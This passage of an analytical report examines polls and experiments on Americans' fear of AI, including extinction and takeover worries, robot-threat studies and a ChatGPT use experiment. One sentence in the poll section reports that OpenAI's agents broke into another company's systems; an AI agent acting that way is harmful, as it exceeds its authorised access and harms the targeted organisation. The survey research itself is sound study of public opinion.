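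Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. "Could potentially" hedges twice, and a system can threaten human survival without ending it. The question also asks about future systems without giving a date. And people can reasonably be "concerned" about something they consider unlikely if it would be terrible, as when they insure a house against fire. The 73% therefore includes both people who expect a catastrophe and people who merely can't rule one out.

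Politico asked about the size of the risk, but one person may call a 5% chance "moderate" and another a 40% chance. Without the moderate answers, the total falls from 63% to 37%. Politico's summary was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams quoted in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That wording is looser than the answers people chose, since anyone who sees even a slight risk also thinks AI could destroy humanity.

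The 33% in the poll by ABC News and its partners includes only people who called the risk high. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%). OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so hacking was recent news, and extinction may have seemed remote by comparison.

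The polls' results are much closer for strong answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned; in Politico's, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty; and in the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk. Some of this similarity may be coincidence, because Quinnipiac's question measured concern and the other two measured perceived risk. Still, "about a third of Americans" is a better summary of serious worry about human survival than any of the larger headline figures.

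Strong answers may exaggerate what people believe. About one in six people told Politico that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, a far bleaker forecast than Hubinger's. Some no doubt meant it, but others may have picked the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI.

The political divide also depends on the wording. The Blaze compared right and left voters in the 2024 presidential election, and 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. Adding those who answered "significant" or "moderate" brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. Both The Blaze and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* emphasised how alike the two sides were. But in the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

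### Do people answer the question or give their view of AI?

Six months before its poll on survival, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI in general and 42% were somewhat concerned. In September the same share, 38%, were very concerned about human survival. AI in general includes jobs, privacy, cheating and fakes as well, so if people had treated the two questions as separate, far fewer should have been very concerned about survival. Many people may have given their overall view of AI both times. The warnings that came out between the two polls could also have raised concern about survival to the same level by coincidence.

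CBS News similarly found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Someone who fears for their income may therefore also tell a pollster that AI will harm people on its own, without having thought much about how.

An older example makes it harder to take such answers literally. In one YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, fewer than the 46% who said the same of AI in YouGov's April 2023 poll. The figure for technology should be larger, because it should include everyone concerned about AI as well as people who fear only other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Some of the difference may come from real changes in opinion between the surveys or from differences in the preceding questions. But naming AI probably also brought to mind a particular danger that the word "technology"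 did not.

A follow-up YouGov poll in 2023 found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned even more Americans than AI did. Some people seem inclined to worry about any catastrophe a pollster mentions.

Questions about likelihood do not avoid these problems. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely various statements about AI were, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) listed the shares who found each somewhat or very likely:

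| Statement | Likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 61% and 53% add up to 114%, at least 14% of the sample must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity. These beliefs are compatible, because people could use a fairly unintelligent machine to start a war. If that is what respondents meant, their fear does not depend on AI becoming smarter than people, which would limit how much the skill hypothesis can explain. But at least 24% thought both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become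 too intellectually advanced to control, and these beliefs are harder to reconcile. A simpler explanation is that people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, in which case 53% overstates how many think AI is likely to destroy humanity.

The following spring, a poll by the magazine The Argument produced a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The sample and wording may explain the difference. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" can mean ruining civilisation or making people less human, whereas "extinct" leaves less room for interpretation. Half of those who expected destruction are unlikely to have changed their minds in seven months, during which AI improved and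 warnings multiplied.

### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

When Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said without prompting that there would be no harm. Misuse therefore probably accounts for much of the concern about survival, so the 73% figure does not measure how many people fear AI takeover.

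The 52% in the forced-choice poll may also worry about autonomous AI. CBS News asked about the two dangers separately and found majorities worried about each, with a larger majority worried about misuse. The two polls are consistent if many people fear both dangers but find a malicious person easier to imagine than a malicious program.

A year earlier, nearly nine in ten adults already thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely, according to a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project reported in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). None of the autumn 2026 polls found nearly as much agreement that the risk of extinction is high, perhaps because hostile governments already exist and already attack computer systems.

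The public also worries more about economic harm than loss of control. When the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, said that people relate to *The Terminator*, a film in which machines kill people, but his own greatest concern was losing jobs, including his, to self-driving trucks.

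Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that news headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument, made by some critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does. In three survey experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

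The experiments help explain how three-quarters of Americans can worry about human survival while worrying more about jobs. They also suggest caution about the autumn polls. If a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe, weeks of warnings from AI researchers may have raised it further, and some of that increase could fade. But responses to the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control were much the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, so the news may have had less effect than the experiments suggest.

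### How deep does the worry go?

Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. About 2% of voters did so and also thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely prioritized AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, and rounding alone could produce that difference. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people prioritized it.

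These voters' answers don't necessarily mean that they "don't care", as Jain's headline says. They could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put prices first. People may also see no point in prioritizing a danger they cannot influence. Theusch sounded resigned when he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." We can't tell from a ranking of issues whether voters are resigned or indifferent.

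How often people worry would be a better guide to the depth of their fear. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction that same year. Together, the figures suggest that at least some people who told a pollster they were concerned gave it little further thought.

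Newer surveys come close to Rethink Priorities' question, but measure something slightly different:

- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impacts with some frequency, and that a majority were concerned about them.
- The Foundation for American Innovation found that about four in ten voters said AI made them feel worried, a smaller share than three years earlier.
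- In August 2026, 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

Each of these shares is larger than the 28% who, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, worried more than a little in 2023. The difference doesn't show that everyday worry has doubled, because people can say that AI worries them without worrying about it day to day, and Rutgers University's figure covers only daily users.

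People's other answers in the same poll can also show how seriously they take extinction. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, but only 17% called AI extremely bad for society. So at least 16% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction but chose a milder description of AI's effect on society. They may have been judging its effect on society today. They might also have found AI useful, since half of the public said it was good for them personally.

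Opinions on policy suggest that the concern is real but limited. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk without supporting a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% preferred to slow down, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

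Measures that require less sacrifice are much more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 91% thought guardrails were at least somewhat important. People can support these measures without believing that extinction is likely, perhaps because they worry about fraud or job losses, or because they distrust AI companies.

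### Which answers show fear of takeover?

Even if many people agree that AI "could" threaten humanity, that is weak evidence that they fear a takeover. It shows mainly that Americans no longer find the idea absurd. The same applies to people who rate the risk of destruction as moderate. Belief that extinction is highly likely or nearly certain is better evidence of fear, but these people may fear other people armed with AI rather than a takeover by AI.

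The AP-NORC result shows how much Americans want humans to stay in control, not how many expect them to lose it. Most people would call it very important for pilots to control their aircraft, but few passengers expect them to lose control. About as many adults in the poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting the country's workers.

When ABC News asked about people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of this, as did 67% of those under 50. This fear is close to a fear of takeover, because machines would not need to seize power if people could no longer decide anything without them. But respondents may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as students who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT. One person told the Associated Press that overuse of AI could make people lazy, and many people who worry about that would never describe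 it as AI takeover.

The best evidence of fear of takeover in these polls is that 33% told Quinnipiac they worried more about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI. But an agent acting by itself could do harm without taking control of anything, and the answer doesn't show how worried they were. If the 38% of Americans who are very concerned about human survival chose autonomous agents at the same 33% rate, about 13% of Americans would hold both views. The two views are probably connected, so the true share may be higher, but it can't exceed 33%.

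Between roughly an eighth and a third of Americans may therefore seriously fear something like AI takeover and consider it their main worry. This estimate leaves out anyone who greatly fears takeover but fears misuse even more. Quinnipiac could make the lower figure exact by publishing how the people who were very concerned about survival answered the question about AI agents.

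## Do experiments show that greater skill causes greater fear?

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether AI's skill makes people worry. The closest tests so far suggest that greater skill sometimes makes people feel more threatened, though usually only slightly.

### Robots that outperform people

In Duplex, human likeness and skill had increased together. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues varied the two separately in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016). They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each a four-minute documentary-style video. A narrator described advances in robotics over real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after elderly people, and an interviewer talked to a robot for about a minute.

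Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, which its designer had modelled on himself. Others saw NAO, which is roughly human in shape but obviously a machine. Both robots spoke in the same recorded voice. In one version of the interview, the robot claimed that robots like it could outperform people at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and the narrator repeated the claim. In the other version, viewers heard only that the robots could do these things. The researchers randomly assigned viewers to the four combinations, with 71 to 86 people in each. They dropped 20 people who had not finished or had finished too fast to have watched the video, which left 311.

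Viewers then rated how far they agreed with ten statements about robots in general, from 1 to 7. Five were about realistic threat, a perceived danger to people's jobs, resources or safety. The other five were about identity threat, and one of them claimed that advances in robotics were challenging "the very essence of what it means to be human". Viewers also rated their support for robotics research from 1 to 10. The average ratings were:

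| Rating | Robot shown | Robots can do the tasks | Robots outperform people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | Android | 4.33 | 4.88 | +0.55 |
| Realistic threat (1–7) | NAO | 4.49 | 4.25 | −0.24 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | Android | 3.87 | 4.56 | +0.69 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | NAO | 3.74 | 3.65 | −0.09 |
| Support for research (1–10) | Android | 5.94 | 5.12 | −0.82 |
| Support for research (1–10) | NAO | 5.21 | 5.85 | +0.64 |

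All three changes were statistically significant for the android, and none were for NAO. But a significant result next to a non-significant one does not prove that the two differ, so the researchers also compared the changes directly. The claim of superiority raised realistic threat by 0.55 points among people who saw the android and lowered it by 0.24 among people who saw NAO, a difference of 0.79 points. If looks and skill had added to threat independently, the two changes would have been about equal. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. For identity threat, the difference was 0.78 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about 3% of the time.

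Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of each factor depends on the other. Among people who had not heard that robots outperform humans, the android was no more threatening than NAO, so a human face alone did not raise threat. Superior skill alone did not clearly raise it either, but the combination did.

People who saw the android and heard the claim rated realistic threat 4.88 on average, less than a point above the middle of the scale. The rise of 0.55 between the two android groups is about 0.4 standard deviations, so their answers overlapped heavily. The interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

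### Why skill alone had no clear effect

Yogeeswaran and colleagues expected the claim of superiority to matter whichever robot people saw. Averaged over the two robots, it raised realistic threat by only about 0.16 points, because a small fall for NAO offset part of the rise for the android. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% confidence interval for this average at −0.14 to 0.45, so a modest general effect of skill is still possible. The average rise in identity threat was 0.30, and its interval only just includes zero. The experiment therefore leaves open whether skill matters by itself.

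The researchers suspected that people saw NAO as a useful machine and assumed that somebody was in charge of it. An android that outperforms people would be harder to tell apart from them and harder to beat in a conflict. People could also no longer point to appearance or ability as what makes humans special. Films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*, in which androids fight people, may have strengthened the association between androids and conflict. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask viewers whether they thought either robot was under control.

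Another reason is that nobody in the experiment saw an unskilled robot. Even the people who heard no comparison with humans learned that the robots could play tennis and chess. In a pilot study, 85 other people watched the interview and rated both robots' abilities between 5.7 and 6.0 out of 7. The experiment therefore compared a very capable robot with an even more capable one, a much smaller gap than that between the old Siri and ChatGPT. The pilot also did not test whether the claim of superiority raised perceived skill further. People who saw the android evidently noticed the claim, since they reacted to it, but people may have found it less believable from NAO.

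The two robots differed in more than human likeness. Some viewers may have found the android repulsive or unfriendly, and the researchers recommended controlling for both in future. NAO was also not very mechanical. People in the pilot rated it 4.05, almost at the midpoint of a scale from "very machine-like" to "very humanlike", and rated the android 5.10.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues wondered whether people would see a robot that looked like an appliance as no threat, however well it performed. Illustrators felt threatened by Midjourney even though it has no face or body, which suggests that a machine doesn't have to look human to seem threatening. But the illustrators feared for their own income, while most people who watched the videos had no reason to fear a robot that plays tennis. Human likeness may therefore matter most when people have no personal stake in a machine's skill.

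### Forecasts of AI taking jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts of job losses from AI affect people. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). The texts predicted that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, and gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

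UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that each text cited experts who thought machine learning and robotics could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and many others. Afterwards, participants estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, although the 2026 text should have worried people most if expecting capable AI soon makes them worry. Only the text with the most distant date, 2060, raised this concern significantly above the control group's level. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found 2060 more credible. This explanation would fit the skill hypothesis, because a forecast can't change what people expect of AI unless they believe it.

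Together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, though UC Merced called the increase modest. This comparison is better evidence about skill than the comparison of dates, because all three texts described machines able to do many kinds of work. But they also mentioned job losses directly, so people may have reacted to the losses rather than to the machines' skill. None of the texts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

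By March 2024, GPT-4 had been available for a year, and many participants must already have heard that AI threatened jobs, so one more forecast may have added little to what they believed. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and Zhang had found something similar before ChatGPT existed. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

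Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, and a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. In a randomised experiment, scientific information about automation's likely effects reduced these concerns, though people's reactions depended on their prior beliefs. Some people may therefore fear automation partly because they overestimate its effect on jobs, and better information can correct that even if the machines don't change.

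### Machines that seem to feel

People notice more about a machine than how well it works. Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and to feel things such as hunger. A program that books a table shows some agency. The skill hypothesis is mostly about agency, since a machine doesn't need feelings to take someone's job or break into a computer system.

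Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that robots unnerve people when they seem capable of experience, meaning able to feel. They were trying to explain the uncanny valley, the idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but recoil from those that are almost human. According to *The Eyes Are the Window to the Uncanny Valley*, people who found a humanlike robot more unsettling than a mechanical one also thought the humanlike one was better able to feel.

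That result could not separate the effect of perceived feelings from that of appearance, so the researchers next changed only what they told people about a machine. People found a machine said to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions" more unnerving than either an ordinary computer or one said to plan and control itself. A humanlike face may therefore disturb people partly because it suggests that the machine can feel.

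Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in four online experiments using written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots able to feel seemed eerier than robots able to plan ahead and control themselves, which in turn seemed eerier than robots that were only tools. Agency made people more uneasy, as the skill hypothesis predicts, but less so than feelings did.

The belief that a machine has feelings could also help explain why viewers felt threatened by the android in Yogeeswaran's experiment. Viewers who thought it had a mind of its own might have worried more about what it would do with its superior abilities, but nobody asked them whether they thought this. Eeriness is also a different reaction from a sense of threat. A person may find a robot that claims to be hungry eerie without expecting it to harm anyone, and a program that plans a cyber attack may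 not seem eerie. The experiments on machines that seem to have feelings are better evidence about why some AI is creepy than about why people fear losing their jobs or losing control.

### Traits that a job requires

People may worry that an AI doctor or judge has too little ability for the job rather than too much, in which case more skill could mean less fear. Dong, Conway and colleagues tested this version of the skill hypothesis in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, using a survey of 10,000 people, 500 in each country, rather than an experiment.

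Participants considered six occupations: doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. For each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI, which used Siri as one example, and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have the same eight traits. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each occupation, also from 0 to 100.

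The researchers counted how many of the eight requirements each person thought AI met. If someone thinks a judge should score 90 for fairness and that AI could reach 70, AI fails that requirement. If the person later decides that AI could reach 95, it passes, and the count rises by one. The theory predicts that fear falls as the count rises.

Each extra requirement that people thought AI met went with a fall in fear of about one point out of 100, so someone who thought it met all eight would be only about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it met none. The number of requirements people thought AI met explained 0.4% of the variation in individual fear, so other factors account for almost all of the differences between people.

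The survey also allows a more direct test of the skill hypothesis. Dong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how highly people rated AI on eight traits and how much they feared it, either across individuals or across countries. However, most of the traits, such as warmth and sincerity, describe character, and only a few, such as competence and intelligence, resemble skill. People were also rating what AI could become, so the survey measured expectations more than the perceived skill of current systems.

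Higher ratings of AI's abilities went with slightly more fear when the researchers held constant both the occupation's requirements and how many of them AI met. A higher rating then means extra ability that does not help AI meet any more requirements. For example, an AI manager might already be determined enough for the job, and more determination might only make it more alarming, which would fit the skill hypothesis. But people who set high requirements also reported more fear, so the pattern could partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers for every question.

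The theory did much better at predicting average fear. Across countries and occupations, the number of requirements that AI met explained about 40% of the variation. Averaging removes many differences between individuals, so this figure does not apply to any one person's fear. It fell to about 15% after the researchers accounted for AI being feared more in some occupations than in others. In China, Japan and Turkey, fear did not fall as AI met more requirements.

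People in all 20 countries ranked AI judges first or second among the six occupations they feared, and they reported more fear of AI judges than the model predicted. Perhaps people object to giving a machine power over them even when they think it would be fair and competent, which would be closer to fear of AI takeover than to doubt about its skill.

Because this was a survey, it cannot show that a mismatch causes fear. Someone may decide that AI could never be sincere because they already dislike the idea of an AI doctor. To test for causation, researchers would have to persuade some participants that AI can be fair or warm and see whether they became less afraid of it.

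### Does humanlike wording have the same effect as a human face?

Most current AI has no face, but journalists and companies often describe it in human terms. Critics say this makes people overestimate AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions also change people's views about responsibility for harm, jobs, safety and human control.

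Between January and May 2026, researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of extracts from articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of the texts used humanlike wording and half did not. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how far each group's views had changed. The researchers kept the substance of the articles the same, so the texts differed in how human they made AI sound but hardly at all in how skilled they made it sound.

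The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect of wording. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI, the data were more probable if the wording had no effect. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI would come to equal human teachers. For the texts about language models alone, the result on losing control was also inconclusive.

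This agrees with half of the robot experiment, in which people who had not heard that robots outperform humans found the android no more threatening than NAO. Hou and colleagues likewise used neutral explanatory articles that did not boast about AI beating people. A closer parallel would compare humanlike and plain descriptions of an AI system that outperforms experts. Human likeness might matter more in that case, though a few pages of text could still have less effect than the sight of an android.

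### Alarm without a better machine

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a set of articles about catastrophic risks, which they called the Doomsday packet. One passage suggested that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively than before. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had shifted than if they had not. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, although this result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after.

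The articles did not change whether people thought AI would replace human workers, and the result on losing control was inconclusive. This is surprising if greater perceived skill causes greater fear. Readers learned that AI was becoming enormously powerful and judged it more harmful, but they did not raise their estimate of how much human work it could do. They may have become more negative because the articles described disasters, not because AI seemed more skilled.

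A public event at Harvard University had a larger effect, on a measure closer to fear of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and a two-sided conversation raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%, assuming no restraint on developers. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Arguments can evidently change people's fears even when AI itself has not improved. The speakers may have persuaded listeners that future AI will be more capable, or they may equally have persuaded them that nobody knows how to control it. The study had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public. Half of this audience already put the risk at 50% or more when they arrived.

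Making a chatbot seem less reliable does not necessarily reduce concern about AI. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which about 45 people used a chatbot that displayed warnings about its answers. They came to see the answers as less consistently correct and read them more cautiously, but their concern about individual AI risks did not change significantly from one week to the next. If concern rises with perceived skill, their concern should have fallen slightly. However, the warnings also drew attention to dangers such as manipulative language, which could have offset any decrease. With so few people, the trial could also have missed a small change.

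A larger experiment could separate these effects. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt. In a simulated chat window, participants clicked to send health questions and watched the answers appear as if a chatbot were typing them. Everyone saw the same prepared conversations, but the researchers randomly varied what they told participants beforehand about the risks of language models. They studied trust and confidence in decisions, not fear.

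Researchers could test the skill hypothesis by giving everyone the same introduction to a chatbot, then showing one group answers from an old, weak model and another group answers from a current one. They would then ask how capable the chatbot seemed and how worried people were about jobs, misuse and takeover. Both sets of answers would have to sound equally warm and humanlike.

### From videos to everyday life

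The finding about androids depends on one four-minute video, two robots and 311 people recruited online in 2016 or earlier. The robots claimed to play tennis and chess, but viewers did not see them do it. Viewers answered questions about threats immediately afterwards, when the claim was fresh and the purpose of the study may have been easy to guess. Any increase in how threatened they felt may not have lasted.

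Contact with a real machine may also reduce some of the unease. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention earlier research in which people got used to an android's appearance after a few meetings. Küster (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, called for more research on groundbreaking robots outside the laboratory, where people mostly encounter them through online videos. A video is therefore a fair stand-in for a first encounter with a new robot, though not for living with one.

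Single experiments could also underestimate the effect of skill. People form their opinions of AI from many articles, and small changes could add up over years of news about systems that pass exams and win competitions. Participants also arrive with opinions already formed from such news, and by 2026 it would be hard to find an American adult with no prior idea of how skilled AI is.

It is also unclear which robot today's chatbots most resemble. ChatGPT has no face, which makes it less humanlike than NAO, but it holds conversations and can speak in a convincing voice, so people might react to it more as they did to the android. If the interaction also applies to software, giving a human voice to a chatbot that outperforms experts could make it more threatening, even though its answers stay the same.

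## Are people who use or know AI well more afraid, or less?

Participants in most of those experiments read about a machine or watched a video of one. Using a system directly might affect people differently. People who use AI are usually less afraid of it than people who don't, and in one randomised experiment, working with ChatGPT made people slightly less worried. But young adults, who use AI more than older people, have become more worried about it.

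### Users are calmer than non-users

In a 2025 survey reported in *AI*, Gallup asked American adults to choose between two views. The first was that AI is just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use for their benefit. The second was that AI is unlike earlier technologies and endangers people and society. Respondents split evenly, with 49% choosing each view. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the first view, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

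Users of less capable products were also calmer than non-users. The gap was 27 points for voice assistants, and roughly 20 points both for smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, and for apps that recommend films or products. Owning a robotic vacuum cleaner is unlikely to convince someone that AI will be good for society, so these gaps probably reflect a liking for new technology that people had before they used these products. The wider gap for generative AI could mean that using ChatGPT has an effect of its own, or that using it daily in 2025 took more enthusiasm than asking Alexa for the weather. Part of the difference may also arise because the generative AI figures cover only daily users and people who had never used it, leaving out everyone in between.

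Fear can also keep people from using AI. In the same survey, 64% said they would resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. If some of them avoided ChatGPT because they already thought AI was dangerous, non-users would be more worried even if using it changed nobody's mind. But only 41% had never used generative AI, so at least 23% of adults must have used it despite intending to resist AI. Some of them may have needed it for work, since 37% of employed adults used it at least weekly, compared with 20% of adults without a job.

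Lack of interest may keep more people from using chatbots than fear does. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reported on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 60% of people who did not use chatbots said this was because they weren't interested. Age and sex probably don't explain much of Gallup's gap, because most demographic groups in its survey were closely split between the two views.

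Gallup's question also combined two judgments, whether AI is new in kind and whether it is harmful. A daily user who thought AI was both unprecedented and wonderful had no suitable answer. People who chose the reassuring answer, that AI is just the latest advance, did not necessarily have a low opinion of it. In the whole sample, 59% expected AI to change society more than the smartphone did, so at least 8% must have believed this and still chosen that answer. The survey therefore cannot show whether daily users were calm because they thought AI was less capable or despite thinking it was more capable.

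Gallup suggested that acceptance of AI might grow as more people used it. According to The Next Web, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from roughly a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. If each new user had become as calm as Gallup's daily users, worry should have fallen by about six points (36% of 16 points), but Pew's measure of concern stayed within a point or two. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions, and bad news about AI could have cancelled out a calming effect. Still, the national figures show no sign of the acceptance Gallup thought might come.

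### A randomised test with ChatGPT

An experiment can separate the effect of using AI from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom through YouGov between 19 and 28 July 2023. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three pieces of work, and told the other 537 to do the same work without it.

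Participants first improved an email about a dispute at work, then judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and finally answered questions about a complicated passage, with each task harder than the last. The median participant took about 28 minutes. The researchers paid twice YouGov's usual rate and offered a bonus to the best 10% in each group, so that people would take the work seriously. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions about their own job prospects, AI in general and government policy.

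In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs or more negative about AI, although the researchers had publicly predicted both before collecting the data. People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI, both for people like themselves and in general. With groups of this size, each difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effects could be quite small or nearly twice as large.

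Few people in either group feared losing their own job to a machine, and that fear did not change. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, reading forecasts of job losses modestly raised concern about unemployment. People learn what others expect from reading a forecast, while getting help with an awkward email mainly shows them that the program is handy. The questions also differed, since Haslberger and colleagues asked participants about their own jobs over the next five years, not about unemployment in general.

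Some subgroups differed in another fear, that of losing one's job to a person with better technological skills, though the average did not show it. Among people without a university degree, 6% of those who worked unaided thought this likely, compared with 14% of those who had used ChatGPT. Among women, the share was lower for those who had used ChatGPT, at 7% compared with 13%. These subgroups are small and the researchers compared many of them, so either result could be due to chance. Still, someone who had struggled with ChatGPT might plausibly start to worry about colleagues who use it well.

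#### Did ChatGPT seem more skilled or less?

The vast majority of people who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, and they ended up less worried than people who had not used it. This is weaker evidence against the skill hypothesis than it looks, because the researchers did not ask both groups how capable AI was, so nobody knows whether using ChatGPT raised or lowered perceived skill. In July 2023 newspapers were full of warnings about AI, and a participant who had imagined something close to a human mind could have found ChatGPT useful and still thought AI less capable than before.

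Participants' written answers at the end of the survey give some support to this second possibility. The researchers asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and used software to sort the words of the answers into three themes. The most common theme was AI's limitations. One respondent wrote that the tools were "regurgitating information that they have scavenged", and others thought that health care or hospitality would always need people. Those who had just used ChatGPT devoted about 1.4 percentage points more of their answers to such limits, and slightly less to job losses and the help that displaced workers would need. These differences are tiny, but one would expect them if using ChatGPT had made it seem less formidable. That would fit the skill hypothesis, because perceived skill and fear would have fallen together.

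Being in control may also have reassured people. The researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey, so participants had to take each task to the program and bring back whatever they wanted to use. They could reject its suggestions at any point. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suspected that the robot NAO did not threaten people because it seemed to be a tool that somebody controlled, and ChatGPT in 2023 was much the same. An experiment in which participants watched a program finish the job without them might turn out differently.

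The calmer participants were nevertheless more supportive of government retraining programmes than the group that had worked unaided. Haslberger and colleagues think people who expected to benefit from AI were concerned for others who might lose out. The journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025), gives this result more prominence than the working paper did. A pollster who asked only about threats to humanity would have missed this concern for others.

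#### How far the result reaches

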